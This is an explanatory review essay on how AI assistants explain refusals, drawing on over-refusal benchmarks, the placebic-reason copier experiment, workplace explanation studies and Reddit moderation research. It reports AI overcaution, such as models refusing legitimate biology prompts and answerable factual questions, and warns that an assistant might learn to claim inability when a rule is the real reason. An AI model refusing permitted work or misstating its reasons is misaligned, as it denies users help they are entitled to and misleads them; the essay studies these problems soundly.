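# Refusal explanations that persuade without informing

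## What a refusal explanation can tell the user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned to write replies from vast amounts of text. The companies that build these assistants also train them to decline some requests, such as those for weapon instructions or a private person's home address. A refusal is any response in which the assistant does not do what the user asked. Many refusals include a refusal reason, the explanation the assistant gives the user for refusing. A refusal without a reason is a bare refusal.

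The reason for a refusal can only help users who can tell that the assistant refused, and some refusals are easy to miss. For an experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote several kinds of refusal. One simply said "I can't answer that", while others added a reason or offered help with a safer, related topic. In the kind they call partial compliance, the reply is deliberately vague and omits the useful details without saying so. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who turn to language models for mental health support, also counts replies that steer the conversation elsewhere as refusals. Someone who receives a vague reply may never notice that the assistant refused, and then has no stated reason to evaluate.

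### The usual grounds, and how often they are mistaken

Most refusal explanations cite harm, the provider's policy, a lack of ability or a lack of knowledge. An assistant that cites harm presents the request as dangerous, illegal or wrong. One that cites policy points to rules its developer has set. Lack of ability covers cases such as a file the assistant cannot open, and lack of knowledge covers questions on which it has found too little or conflicting evidence. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which sorted the refusals of 16 models, treats missing knowledge as a form of missing ability. It also points out that inability places responsibility on the assistant, policy on an authority outside the conversation, and an ethical objection on the person who asked. This affects what the user does next. A person who hears "I can't open that file" will try another tool,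 while a person who hears that the request is harmful may drop it, or take offence and reword it.

Two leading developers have published guidance on what a refusal should contain, and their guidance differs somewhat. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, says that in most cases the assistant should briefly explain why it cannot answer in full and then give whatever safe help it can. If the user has openly stated an illicit purpose, a plain refusal is enough. The recommended reply to a user who wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim gives no reason, only an apology and some legitimate ways to press the insurer. OpenAI is stricter when local law forces an omission beyond the company's own limits, and requires the assistant to tell the user what type of information is missing and why. According to OpenAI's *Model Release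 Notes*, the company revised the document in August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, puts more weight on disclosing a refusal than on justifying it. Claude may keep its reasons to itself where that seems prudent, but it should be open that it is not helping and tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere. Part of the background is that businesses that build products on Claude may restrict it without giving reasons. In one example, an airline instructs its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather, probably to avoid seeming to predict delays. The assistant can tell a passenger that it can't discuss the weather, but it can only guess why.

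Assistants also make mistaken refusals, in which they turn down requests that, by their own rules or abilities, they should have answered. Researchers call this tendency over-refusal. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of models that audit cancer treatment recommendations, describes it as the rejection of harmless or permissible requests close to a cautiously drawn safety boundary. Over-refusal can be common. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a set of biology research prompts, models refused in 845 of 4,226 trials (20.0%) with prompts written to be legitimate, and three models refused more than half the time. One of these, GPT-5.5, refused the harmless prompts more often (57.9%) than the borderline ones (51.9%), so a scientist who took each of its refusals as a sign of danger would often have been wrong.

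Those figures judge refusals by the researchers' idea of a legitimate request. A provider may have decided to block whole areas of biology, in which case some of those refusals were correct under the system's own rules. This problem is smaller for refusals based on lack of knowledge, because the test is whether the model could have answered. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 wrongly refused 56.77% of answerable factual questions. The same model had the lowest rate of invented facts when it did answer.

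### Three beliefs that a reason can change

A refusal reason may change the reader's view of that refusal, of where the system's limit lies, or of how far to trust its other answers. In each case the aim is calibrated trust, which is higher when the system is right and lower when it is wrong. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explanations for an AI tool that analyses skin lesions, makes the general point that people's judgements should follow what the system can do, and that more trust is not desirable in itself.

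Calibrated trust in a refusal means accepting it when it is right and doubting it when it is mistaken. A refusal is right, in this sense, if it follows the provider's rule, even if the user thinks the rule is a bad one. Overreliance, the general term for following an AI system when it is wrong, here means giving up on a question that the system should have answered. The opposite error is to treat a right refusal as a glitch and keep rewording the request until the system complies. A user who sees that a refusal follows the rule but disagrees with the rule has a complaint for the company, and no reason to expect a second try to go better.

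Trust about the limit is calibrated when the user's expectations of what the system will and will not do match what it does. Zheng and colleagues link this to mental models, the working pictures that people form of a system, and say that an accurate picture protects against both overreliance and underuse. Underuse is harder to notice after a refusal, because a person who concludes from one refusal that the assistant "doesn't do medicine" just stops bringing it questions that it would have answered well. Researchers can measure this understanding as counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict what the model does when the request is changed. A user who can make these predictions may still be unable to judge the single refusal. The airline passenger, for example, knows exactly where the limit is but cannot tell whether it is sensible.

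A user's trust in the system's other answers is calibrated when it rises and falls with their accuracy. Refusals could help with this, because an assistant that declines when its evidence is poor may be more reliable when it does answer. Nahar and colleagues tested whether people draw this inference. Each of 599 participants rated 18 replies from an assistant that refused zero, two or four times. Some of those who saw refusals also saw a short reason, such as that the assistant had found conflicting information. Participants judged the remaining answers about equally accurate in every group, whether or not they saw reasons. They were right not to rate the refusing assistant's answers higher, because the researchers had made half of the remaining answers false in every group. It is still unknown whether users would notice if an assistant's refusals did make its remaining answers more accurate.

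What a refusal explanation can tell the user depends a good deal on the reason for refusing. An explanation that cites missing evidence is at least relevant to the system's accuracy, but a refusal to explain how to build a bomb gives the user no reason to trust or doubt what the same assistant writes about tax law.

### Why refusals are harder to judge than answers

Users can check an assistant's answers by running the code, looking up a date in an encyclopaedia, or comparing a dose with the leaflet in the box. Over weeks of use, these checks teach them where the assistant is weak. A mistaken refusal gives them only the stated reason to check. If they accept that reason, nothing later shows them that the refusal was a mistake, so they have little chance to learn from experience which refusals to doubt.

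The user has only weak ways around this. They can ask another assistant, but it has different rules and knowledge, so its answer does not show that the first should have answered too. Rewording the request sometimes works, but then the assistant has been inconsistent, and the user still cannot tell whether the mistake was the refusal or the later answer. Refusals that cite a lack of knowledge are probably the easiest to test, because a user who quickly finds the information elsewhere can reasonably doubt the explanation. Refusals that cite harm may be the hardest, because judging the harm often requires the knowledge that the assistant has withheld.

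*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) calls a task "hardly assessable" when the user cannot easily tell a correct output from an incorrect one. This is different from being difficult, since a maze may be hard to solve but anyone can check a finished route. Choosing a chess move is hardly assessable for a weak player, who cannot tell whether a suggested move is the best one. The researchers argue that people who cannot check an output rely on other cues, including the explanation. In their experiment, 162 people labelled items with help from a system that was wrong half the time. Those who also saw explanations, which were built to justify whatever the system had predicted, trusted it more and adopted its predictions more often. All the tasks were hard to assess, so the contrast with checkable tasks rests on the researchers' reading of earlier studies. The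 outputs were not refusals either, but a refusal fits their description closely. If the researchers are right, users will give a refusal reason more weight than they would give the same words beside an answer they could verify.

### One question and four reasons

Suppose a carer asks an assistant how far apart she may give two common medicines to a two-year-old, and the assistant refuses. This example is useful because the stakes are plain and the carer cannot easily check the refusal herself. Outright refusals of medical questions have become rare. In *HealMed* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in many languages, GPT-5.4 explicitly declined 0.06% of the open-ended questions and GPT-4o declined 0.44%, not counting replies that declined the main point but contained some useful information.

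Suppose the assistant's rules forbid giving dosing times for children under six but allow it for adults, so the refusal is right. Suppose also that the carer is considering two more requests. The first is the same question about the same two medicines, but for herself, which the assistant would answer. The second is how often to give the two-year-old just one of the medicines, which the assistant would refuse to answer. The table shows what she could predict from each of four versions of the refusal.

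| What follows "I can't help with that" | Both medicines, for the carer herself (would be answered) | One medicine, for the child (would be refused) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No basis for a prediction | No basis for a prediction |
| "because I am unable to assist with this." | No basis for a prediction | No basis for a prediction |
| "because your safety matters." | Suggests a refusal, which is wrong | Suggests a refusal, which is correct |
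| "I don't give dosing times for a two-year-old, because the safe gap depends on the child's weight and the exact products. For an adult I could tell you the usual gap. A pharmacist can answer this for your child." | An answer, which is correct | A refusal, which is correct |

The second version is worded as a reason but gives the user no more information than the first. This is a placebic reason, which adds nothing to what the listener already knew. The term goes back to a 1970s experiment at a photocopier.

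The appeal to safety hints that the assistant refused because of possible harm rather than a gap in its knowledge. But the carer's safety matters whichever medicine she asks about and whoever takes it, so if she takes the explanation seriously, she should expect a refusal every time. She correctly predicts a refusal to the question about the child, but only because she predicts a refusal to every question. She also misses an answer about her own medicines that she could have had.

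With the fourth version she can predict both outcomes. She would still be unsure about a nine-year-old, because the reason doesn't specify where the cutoff is between age two and adulthood. The mention of a pharmacist is useful practical help, but it doesn't improve her understanding of the limit. It may well make the whole reply more welcome, which makes the effect of the reason itself harder to measure.

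Suppose instead that the child is seven, and the assistant has mistakenly used the age of a younger brother whom the carer mentioned in the same message. By its own rule, the assistant should have answered. The first three versions would read exactly the same and give her no way to notice the mistake. The fourth mentions a "two-year-old", so she can see the error and correct it. A specific reason lets the user check the system's premises against facts that the system may not have.

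A specific reason informs the user only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the model's decision. If a filter had blocked the carer's message only because it named those two medicines together, the assistant would refuse the adult question too, and the fourth version would have led her to a confident but wrong prediction.

An informative reason helps the user judge the refusal or predict the system's next decisions. A reassuring reason raises acceptance or satisfaction without helping the user do either. Both definitions depend on how the reason affects readers, so its wording alone can't show which kind it is. For example, "Your safety matters" looks like a reassuring reason, but it may not reassure anyone who reads it.

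An experiment could test whether giving a reason for a refusal changes how often people accept refusals, how well they tell right refusals from mistaken ones (their discrimination), or both. Researchers could show people a mixture of right and mistaken refusals, some with a reason and some without, and record which ones they accept. If the reasons only persuade, people would accept more of both kinds. Informative reasons would improve discrimination, which is separate from general willingness to accept refusals and so could improve while the total number accepted stayed the same.

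## Experiments on empty reasons between people

The best-known evidence that an empty reason can persuade people comes from an experiment at a photocopier in a New York university library. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) report that an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to pay for their copies and asked to use the machine first, mentioning either 5 or 20 pages to copy. Some people heard only this request. Others also heard a reason that told them nothing new, "because I have to make copies", and the rest heard a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The researchers called the empty reason "placebic", after placebo pills, which have no active ingredient.

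They also compared small favours, where the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, with large ones, where the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

| What the experimenter added to the request | Small favour | Large favour | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) | 37.5% (15 of 40) |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) | 50% (20 of 40) |
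| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) | 62.5% (25 of 40) |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For large favours, it worked no better than giving no reason, while the real reason seemed to help.

### The script explanation

Langer and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They borrowed the idea of a script from the psychologist Robert Abelson, who used the word for the sequence of events people expect in a familiar situation. The researchers thought that granting many small favours had taught most adults a simple script, in which someone asks for a favour and gives a reason, and the listener agrees. A person following the script notices that there is a reason but doesn't take in what it is.

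The experiment could distinguish following a script from listening carefully. People who think about the content of a request should treat the empty reason like no reason, because it adds no information, though they might agree more often when told about the rush. People who follow the script should treat the empty reason like the real one and agree to both more often than to the bare request. The researchers expected people to follow the script only when the favour was small. A large favour gives people a motive to attend to the words, so the empty reason should then work no better than no reason.

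Theories of persuasion make a similar distinction. Luttrell, Briñol and Petty connect mindful thinking with the central route to persuasion, in which people work through the arguments. People thinking mindlessly pay less attention to the same task and rely on interpretations they already have. If people treat refusal reasons this way too, how closely they examine them should depend heavily on the stakes. A carer who needs to know when she can give a child the next dose has a strong motive to examine the reason for a refusal, while someone who idly asks an assistant for a rude limerick has little.

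There are other possible explanations for why people stepped aside at the copier. Langer and colleagues concede that their subjects may have been thinking hard about something other than the reason. In the blog post *Generalization and truth* (2009), the linguist Mark Liberman suggests that the empty reason was so silly that people may have agreed out of pity, amusement or reluctance to argue. The bare request was also shorter than the other two, so length itself may have had an effect.

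A user may accept a refusal because they mistake an empty reason for a real one, or because they see that the reason is empty but don't think the request is worth an argument. Only the first user has a false idea of what the assistant has explained. The copier experiment recorded whether people agreed but not what they thought of the reason, so it can't distinguish between these two responses.

### Two experiments with meaningless mail

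Langer and colleagues ran two more experiments to test the broader idea that people comply when a message has a familiar form, whatever its content. In both, they sent people pointless mail and counted how many complied. Neither experiment compared letters with and without a reason.

In one experiment, the researchers mailed a questionnaire to 40 Manhattan doctors and 40 people picked from the telephone directory, asking, for example, whether the subway or the bus was more enjoyable. The cover letter had no letterhead or anything else to suggest that it came from a legitimate authority. Some letters politely requested a reply and others demanded one, with or without a signature. The researchers assumed that signed requests and unsigned demands were the usual forms, and that doctors, who receive a lot of mail, would respond to them out of habit. Doctors returned 55% of the letters in the usual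 forms and 32% of the others, while people from the directory returned 20% and 37%. The researchers then suggested that the directory group was probably used to a different style of letter, which is plausible, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

In the other experiment, the researchers were more careful and first established which kind of memo was familiar. They collected 83 memos from the wastepaper baskets of 20 university secretaries and found that 68% were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked only for its own return to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who got an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who got one of the less familiar forms. That difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.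 It is also hard to call the secretaries mindless, because putting a sheet of paper in the internal mail takes a few seconds and an employee might sensibly assume that somebody in the building wanted it.

Unlike the copier experiment, the mail experiments suggest that regular users of an assistant could come to accept a standard refusal without reading it, because they see many refusals, often in nearly the same words. They could equally learn that the standard words are empty and start to ignore them. The memos can't show which is more likely, because each secretary received only one.

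### How much 120 people can show

The famous part of the copier result comes from two groups of 15 people. Fourteen people agreed to a small favour after an empty reason, and nine agreed after no reason. With groups this small, chance alone can produce large gaps.

The standard error gives a sense of how large. It is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if someone repeated the experiment many times with new people. For the difference between two percentages it depends on the rates and on the number of people in each group:

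standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

With both sizes of favour combined, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. With 40 people in each group, the standard error of that gain is √(0.375 × 0.625/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/40), or about 0.11 (11 percentage points). The next table applies the same calculation to the other comparisons. Its last column shows a rough range of effects compatible with the data, about two standard errors either side of each estimate.

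| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reason against none, all favours | +12.5 | 11 | −9 to +34 |
| Empty reason against none, small favours | +33 | 14 | +6 to +61 |
| Empty reason against none, large favours | 0 | 12 | −24 to +24 |
| Gain for small favours minus gain for large ones | +33 | 19 | −3 to +70 |
| Real reason against none, all favours | +25 | 11 | +4 to +46 |

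Across all favours, the data are compatible with an empty reason helping a lot, doing nothing or slightly putting people off. The gain for small favours looks more certain, but the formula is unreliable when a group is this small and nearly everyone in it agrees. Fisher's exact test, which suits such cases better, gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Langer and colleagues report a significant result for small favours, but they compared the bare request with the empty and real reasons combined.

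The claim that the effect depends on the stakes is also uncertain. It requires the empty reason to help more with small favours than with large ones. The estimated difference is 33 points, but it combines the errors of four small groups and has a standard error of 19, so the true difference could be very large or zero. Langer and colleagues also found only a tendency for the real reason to do better than the other two wordings when the favour was large. The clearest effect in the pooled data is that people are more willing to give way to someone in a rush.

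Some features of the design add to the doubt. The size of the favour depended partly on how many pages each person had brought, which the researchers could not assign at random. People with many pages may have differed from people with few in their job, hurry or copying habits. The male experimenter knew what the study was meant to show, while the female experimenter did not, and more people agreed to her requests. The researchers found no sign that the effect of the reasons differed between the two, but 120 people are too few to rule out a difference.

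Popular accounts usually leave out both the uncertainty and the large favours. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote in 2003 that people rejected bare requests and accepted almost anything in the form of an explanation. Liberman replied in his post that people turned down the empty reason half the time overall, and 76% of the time when the favour was large. Like Kahneman, a research brief from the Colorado Judicial Branch concludes from the three experiments that people are more likely to do something if they hear a reason, even an illogical or irrelevant one, but the copier data show no such gain for large favours.

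### Attempts to repeat the result

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, used copying-machine requests again to test whether people listen to the reason, varying whether it described something the person asking could control. In the first study, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, compared controllable reasons with the original wordings. Fewer people again agreed when the reason was controllable, and neither study reproduced the 1978 pattern. In a fourth study, Folkes gave 69 students instructions meant to make them think about the requests, and their answers fitted her view that people process what they hear.

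"I don't want to wait" worked less well than illness, so at least some people paid attention to more than whether a reason was given. But not wanting to wait is a poor reason rather than an empty one. It shows that the person asking is merely impatient, which may have annoyed people who would have accepted a meaningless phrase. The failure to reproduce the original pattern is more direct evidence against the placebic effect, although the two studies, with 42 and 96 people, could easily have missed a moderate effect.

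Langer, Chanowitz and Blank replied in the same journal that the new results gave them no reason to change their position that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. This is consistent with their 1978 paper, where the empty reason worked only for small favours. Their position is much weaker than the lesson most readers took from that paper, and it is hard to test unless the theory specifies in advance when people will be mindful, which was supposed to depend on the size of the favour.

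The most thorough account of later work on the copier experiment is in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, a health study by Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018). They knew of only one published direct replication, by Key, Edlund, Sagarin and Bizer in 2009, which succeeded. Compared with no reason, the empty reason had an effect of d = 0.67 and the real reason d = 0.69. Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For a yes-or-no decision, 0.67 corresponds roughly to a rise from 60% agreement to a little over 80%.

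This is the best support for the original finding, and the two reasons had nearly equal effects, as script theory predicts. However, Key and colleagues excluded 34 of their 163 participants, about a fifth. Exclusions can be justified in a field experiment, where people interrupt or misunderstand, but removing that many can shift the result in either direction.

Other researchers tested the idea with different kinds of request and found smaller effects. Heino and colleagues calculated effect sizes from two such studies. In Pollock and colleagues' 1998 study, reasons of either kind raised agreement to small requests by d = 0.22, or 0.43 with an additional persuasion condition included. In Slugoski's 1995 study, the effect was 0.15 for requests perceived as small and 0.21 for those perceived as large, which fits poorly with script theory because the theory predicts more influence for smaller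 requests. For Folkes's studies, Heino and colleagues put the combined effect of having a reason at d = −0.026, practically zero.

Heino and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment of their own. The participants were Finnish vocational students who had agreed to wear a motion sensor for seven days as part of a trial on physical activity. Of 375 students, 280 chose to receive a text every morning reminding them to put it on. The researchers randomly assigned these students to a plain reminder or one that began with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". In *The myth of the magical "Because"*, a blog post about an earlier version of the work, Heino (2016) recalls being enchanted by findings of this kind during a previous career in marketing.

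The reasons made no detectable difference to how long students wore the sensor. Students who received them wore it for an average of 4,550 minutes (about 76 hours) over the week, and those who received plain reminders wore it for 4,480 (about 75 hours). The analysis ruled out effects larger than about d = 0.3 in either direction. A Bayesian comparison of how well competing hypotheses fit the data favoured equal wearing times by a factor of 12 over a model in which the two groups and the students without reminders all differed.

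The researchers acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They had planned to try a new message on the second wave of students, but after seeing no effect in the first wave, they collected more data on the same messages instead. That makes ordinary p-values unreliable, which is one reason they used Bayesian methods. They registered the study only after recruitment had begun. About three quarters of the students who answered a follow-up question said they had read the messages on at least four mornings, so some reasons went unread.

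A bigger difficulty is that the task was very different from the copier request. The students had already agreed to wear the sensor and mostly just had to remember it. Wearing a device all day for a week is also more of a burden than waiting for someone to copy five pages. The trial therefore counts against the broad claim that reasons increase compliance, but Heino and colleagues say it can't decide the narrower claim that reasons do so when the favour is small. They nevertheless call the whole line of work a degenerating research programme, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for research that keeps adjusting its theory to fit awkward results and predicts little that is new.

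That verdict is fair to the popular claim, though it seems a little harsh given the 2009 replication. An empty reason may make people somewhat more willing to grant small, easy requests, perhaps mainly face to face. The evidence for even that is one small experiment, one successful replication with many exclusions, and a few mixed results. There is no good evidence that an empty reason wins agreement when the listener has something to lose.

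The wording of the Finnish messages is also relevant to refusals. "Because your participation is precious" expresses appreciation, so it is not placebic in the strict sense. It is much closer to "because your safety matters" in the carer's example, a warm phrase that would suit any recipient on any occasion. The Finnish phrases apparently had no effect, which gives designers reason to doubt that such phrases always influence people.

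### From granting a favour to being denied one

The person at the copier hears the reason before deciding whether to let a stranger go first, whereas the user of an AI assistant is the one asking and has already been refused. Accepting the refusal might mean dropping the question, trying another source or feeling less annoyed. These all differ from letting someone go first, and an empty reason could affect one without affecting the others. Studies of people who were told why they were turned down, for example for a job, are closer to the user's position.

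The two situations also differ in what people lose by accepting the reason. Refusing a small favour at the copier can be more trouble than granting it, because the stranger is standing there and the delay is short. A refused user loses whatever they wanted from the answer, and can reword the request without embarrassing anyone. If script theory is right, users should therefore examine the reason more closely when the request matters to them. An empty reason should then work best on casual requests, where a mistaken refusal also does the least damage. That would be reassuring, but the evidence for the theory is not strong enough to rely on it.

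Close attention helps only if the listener can recognise an empty reason by examining it. People can see without expertise that "I have to make copies" adds nothing to a request to use a copier, but users often lack the knowledge to judge a refusal that cites harm.

Research on explanations suggests that people often can't tell an empty reason from an informative one. *Whispering sweet nothings* (2019), a review of how sales talk undermines the official disclosures given to home-loan customers, discusses the copier study alongside experiments in which people judged the quality of explanations. In one, adding a mathematical formula to a research abstract improved its rating among people with postgraduate degrees outside mathematics, science and technology, but not among those with degrees in these fields. Other experiments found that irrelevant details about the brain made psychological explanations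 more convincing. People can also miss that an explanation is circular if it restates the claim in sufficiently different words. "I can't help with this because it falls outside what I'm able to assist with" is circular in this way, though less obviously than the reason given in the copier study.

These experiments concern what people believe, so they are arguably more relevant to refusals than the copier experiment is. They also suggest that an empty reason can persuade even attentive readers if it uses technical language they can't evaluate. But the participants judged the explanations as outsiders with nothing at stake. A user who wanted the answer has more reason to be suspicious, and may know more about the subject than the assistant assumes. Researchers have since given placebic explanations to users of AI systems, which removes some of the guesswork about how such users respond.

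The copier experiment also had no right answer about which of the 120 people should have given way, so a higher rate of agreement can't show whether anyone judged the request better. This applies even to the reason that Langer and colleagues labelled real information, which was that the experimenter was in a rush. That reason gave people something relevant to consider, and 15 of the 16 who heard it with a small favour agreed. But it was probably false, because the experimenter had been sitting at a table waiting for someone to approach the machine. A specific refusal reason can mislead a user in the same way, however carefully the user reads it.

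## Studies of people who were told why they were turned down

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how employees react when a manager denies a request, cuts their pay or lays them off, and whether an explanation softens the reaction. Like users after a refusal, these employees often know little about how the manager reached the decision. Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, review this research and note that the explanation may be the main evidence employees have about whether a decision was fair.

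Bies and Shapiro published some of the first experiments in 1987. They asked business students to judge a manager who had behaved improperly. Half the students also read an account that attributed the behaviour to mitigating circumstances, and they thought the manager was fairer and more deserving of support. Bies and Shapiro found the same result in a second experiment, which used two different organisational settings, and the effect depended on how adequate the students found the account. In a follow-up that Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe, business students recalled a time when their own boss had denied a request. Those who rated the explanation as more adequate thought the boss was fairer and felt less anger and resentment, although people who already liked their boss may have remembered the explanation more kindly.

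Later studies mostly agreed. In *To justify or excuse?*, Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003) pooled 54 independent samples and found that explanations had strong effects. People who received an explanation, or a better one, judged the decision fairer and cooperated more. They were also less likely to retaliate (for example, with complaints or theft) or to withdraw by resigning or taking their business elsewhere.

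Explanations mattered more when the outcome was bad for the recipient, whereas the empty reason in the copier study helped only with small favours. The results may differ because most workplace explanations have some content to examine.

### Excuses and justifications

Researchers distinguish two main kinds of explanation. In an excuse, the speaker admits that the outcome is bad but denies responsibility. A boss refusing a pay rise, for example, might say that head office has frozen all salaries. In a justification, the speaker accepts responsibility but denies that the outcome is as bad as it looks. The boss might appeal to a higher goal, such as saving a colleague's job, or make a more favourable comparison, such as with the smaller rises at a rival firm.

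Refusal reasons fit these categories fairly well. "I can't open that file" is an excuse, while "I won't help because this could hurt someone" is a justification that appeals to a higher goal. A reason that cites policy is harder to classify because it works as an excuse for the assistant, which did not write the policy, but not for the company that wrote it.

Shaw and colleagues found that excuses worked better than justifications, as they had predicted from fairness theory. According to this theory, people who receive bad news ask whether another decision would have left them better off, whether the decision-maker could have acted differently (which an excuse addresses), and whether the decision-maker should have (which a justification addresses). An employee can easily argue with a boss about what is right, but has little to say if the boss had no choice.

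This finding gives developers an awkward incentive. If they train an assistant to keep users satisfied, it may learn to say "I can't" when its rules forbid it to answer. The user would probably resent the refusal less but would be misled about the reason for it. Researchers have since directly compared ethical and technical refusals by AI systems.

Excuses do not always work best. In a 1996 study by Conlon and Murray, described by Bobocel and Zdaniuk, customers who had complained about a product reacted better to company replies that accepted responsibility, such as apologies and justifications, than to excuses. Conlon and Murray reasoned that people who complain have already decided who is to blame. In another experiment, participants who imagined a manager denying their request found him friendlier, but a weaker leader, when he shifted responsibility to others. A user of a commercial assistant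 is arguably more like a customer than an employee, so the advantage of excuses may not apply.

### Adequate in whose view?

People in these studies cared about what the explanation said. In a series of experiments by Greenberg, explanations worked better when they gave thorough information about how and why the decision was made, and when the speaker showed concern for the recipient. They worked best with both.

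Expressing concern without giving information can backfire. Skarlicki, Folger and Gee gave people a bad outcome with a polite message or an apology that had no real content. These people thought the outcome less fair, and suspected manipulation more, than people who received no message. Bobocel and Farrell similarly found that an inadequate excuse for a diversity policy made it seem less fair than no explanation did. These results should most worry anyone who writes refusals such as "because your safety matters", since such a phrase may make people trust the speaker less.

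In this research, an explanation is "adequate" if the recipient thinks it is, so a false one can qualify. Suppose a boss tells an employee that head office has frozen salaries when it hasn't. The employee has no way to know this, and if the account is detailed and sympathetic, will probably rate the explanation as adequate and the boss as fair. Recipients also judge explanations partly by who gives them. In a hospital that was changing how nurses worked, Rousseau and Tijoriwala found that nurses were more likely to believe management's reasons if they had a good relationship with the hospital and if their coworkers believed those reasons.

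Researchers have warned managers since the 1980s that an explanation can't simply cover up a deception. The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from explanations that people found inadequate or insincere, so we can't learn from it what happens when a lie is convincing. Ratings of fairness also don't measure whether people can tell a right decision from a mistaken one.

Convincing explanations can also do harm. Several studies of job selection found that applicants who received an adequate explanation for their rejection were less confident in their own abilities afterwards. Bobocel and Zdaniuk suggest that people look for the cause in themselves when a rejection seems fair. This may be useful feedback if the rejection was right, but if it was a mistake, a good explanation has convinced a capable person that they are not capable. A user who accepts that a harmless question was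 dangerous could similarly come to doubt their own judgement.

*Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009), the main meta-analysis on job applicants, combined 26 samples with 3,481 people. Explanations affected how fair applicants thought the process was, their view of the organisation, their motivation during tests and their scores on cognitive ability tests. The effect on perceived fairness was larger in real hiring than in the laboratory, which suggests that it isn't just a product of artificial experiments. But an explanation can improve a test score only if applicants hear it before the test. Part of this evidence therefore concerns explanations of a procedure given before anyone had been rejected, which makes the meta-analysis less relevant to refusals.

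### What people do after moderators remove their posts

Unlike ratings, people's later behaviour might show whether an explanation taught them where a limit is. The largest studies of such behaviour looked at Reddit, a discussion site with thousands of communities, each with its own rules. Volunteer moderators and automated programs remove posts that break the rules and sometimes tell the user why.

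In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to consider posting again, much like the employees in the workplace studies.

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, looked at what users did next. They analysed a sample of 32 million posts, and used topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they share, to find out what the explanations contained. Many of them taught users about the norms of the community. The researchers then built regression models that related explanations to a user's later posts and later removals. A regression for a yes-or-no outcome such as removal usually has this form, where *p*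 is the probability of a later removal:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b × (explanation given) + other factors

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds. A 20% chance of removal means odds of 0.25, or one to four. If *b* is negative, users who received an explanation had lower odds of a later removal than otherwise similar users who did not.

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found that explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, so the benefit of an explanation does not seem to depend on a person writing it. This is encouraging for the use of explanations in AI assistants' refusals.

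The result fits the idea that explanations teach people the rules, but the researchers did not assign explanations at random. Moderators may explain more often when a user seems well-meaning, and such users might have done better anyway. Communities that explain their removals may also have clearer rules. A regression can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured, and the data do not include moderators' impressions of users.

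Another problem is that some users whose posts are removed without explanation never notice. A blog post about the study, *The Benefits of Explainable Content Moderation*, reports that silent removal kept people posting as long as they didn't notice it, whereas explanations deterred some from posting again. Comparing explained and unexplained removals therefore partly means comparing people who know that a moderator removed their post with people who don't. A study that compared explained refusals with deliberately vague answers would have the same problem. To isolate the effect of the reason, researchers need a comparison group that is clearly refused but given no reason.

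*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan et al., 2019) suggests that simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. It studied removed comments in ChangeMyView, a Reddit community for debate. After a removal, users broke fewer rules, wrote less toxic comments, argued more successfully and took part more. But people who have just broken a rule may behave better afterwards anyway, because the lapse was unusual for them. The study therefore also used the delay before some removals, when a user had broken a rule but had not yet been penalised. With this method, the only effect of removal that remained was the fall in rule-breaking.

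A more recent observational study is consistent with the 2019 result. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, reports that Shan and Qiu followed about 10,000 users in 40 communities. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and received more upvotes, and both changes were larger when they had received an explanation or guidelines. The 2019 result is therefore less likely to be due to chance, though moderators again chose who received explanations.

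*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) partly tests whether people learn from explanations. It matched users who had commented in a thread with a public removal explanation to similar users who had not. The bystanders later posted more, but the quality of their posts did not improve significantly. This is weak evidence that explanations fail to teach, because commenting in a thread doesn't prove that someone read the explanation, but it does show that people can participate more without participating better.

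### Learning the rule or learning to get past it

Even a real fall in removals could mean that users understood the rule, became so cautious that they stopped posting things it allows, or found a way around the filter. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier research had not established whether users who carry on after an explanation are following the norms or evading them.

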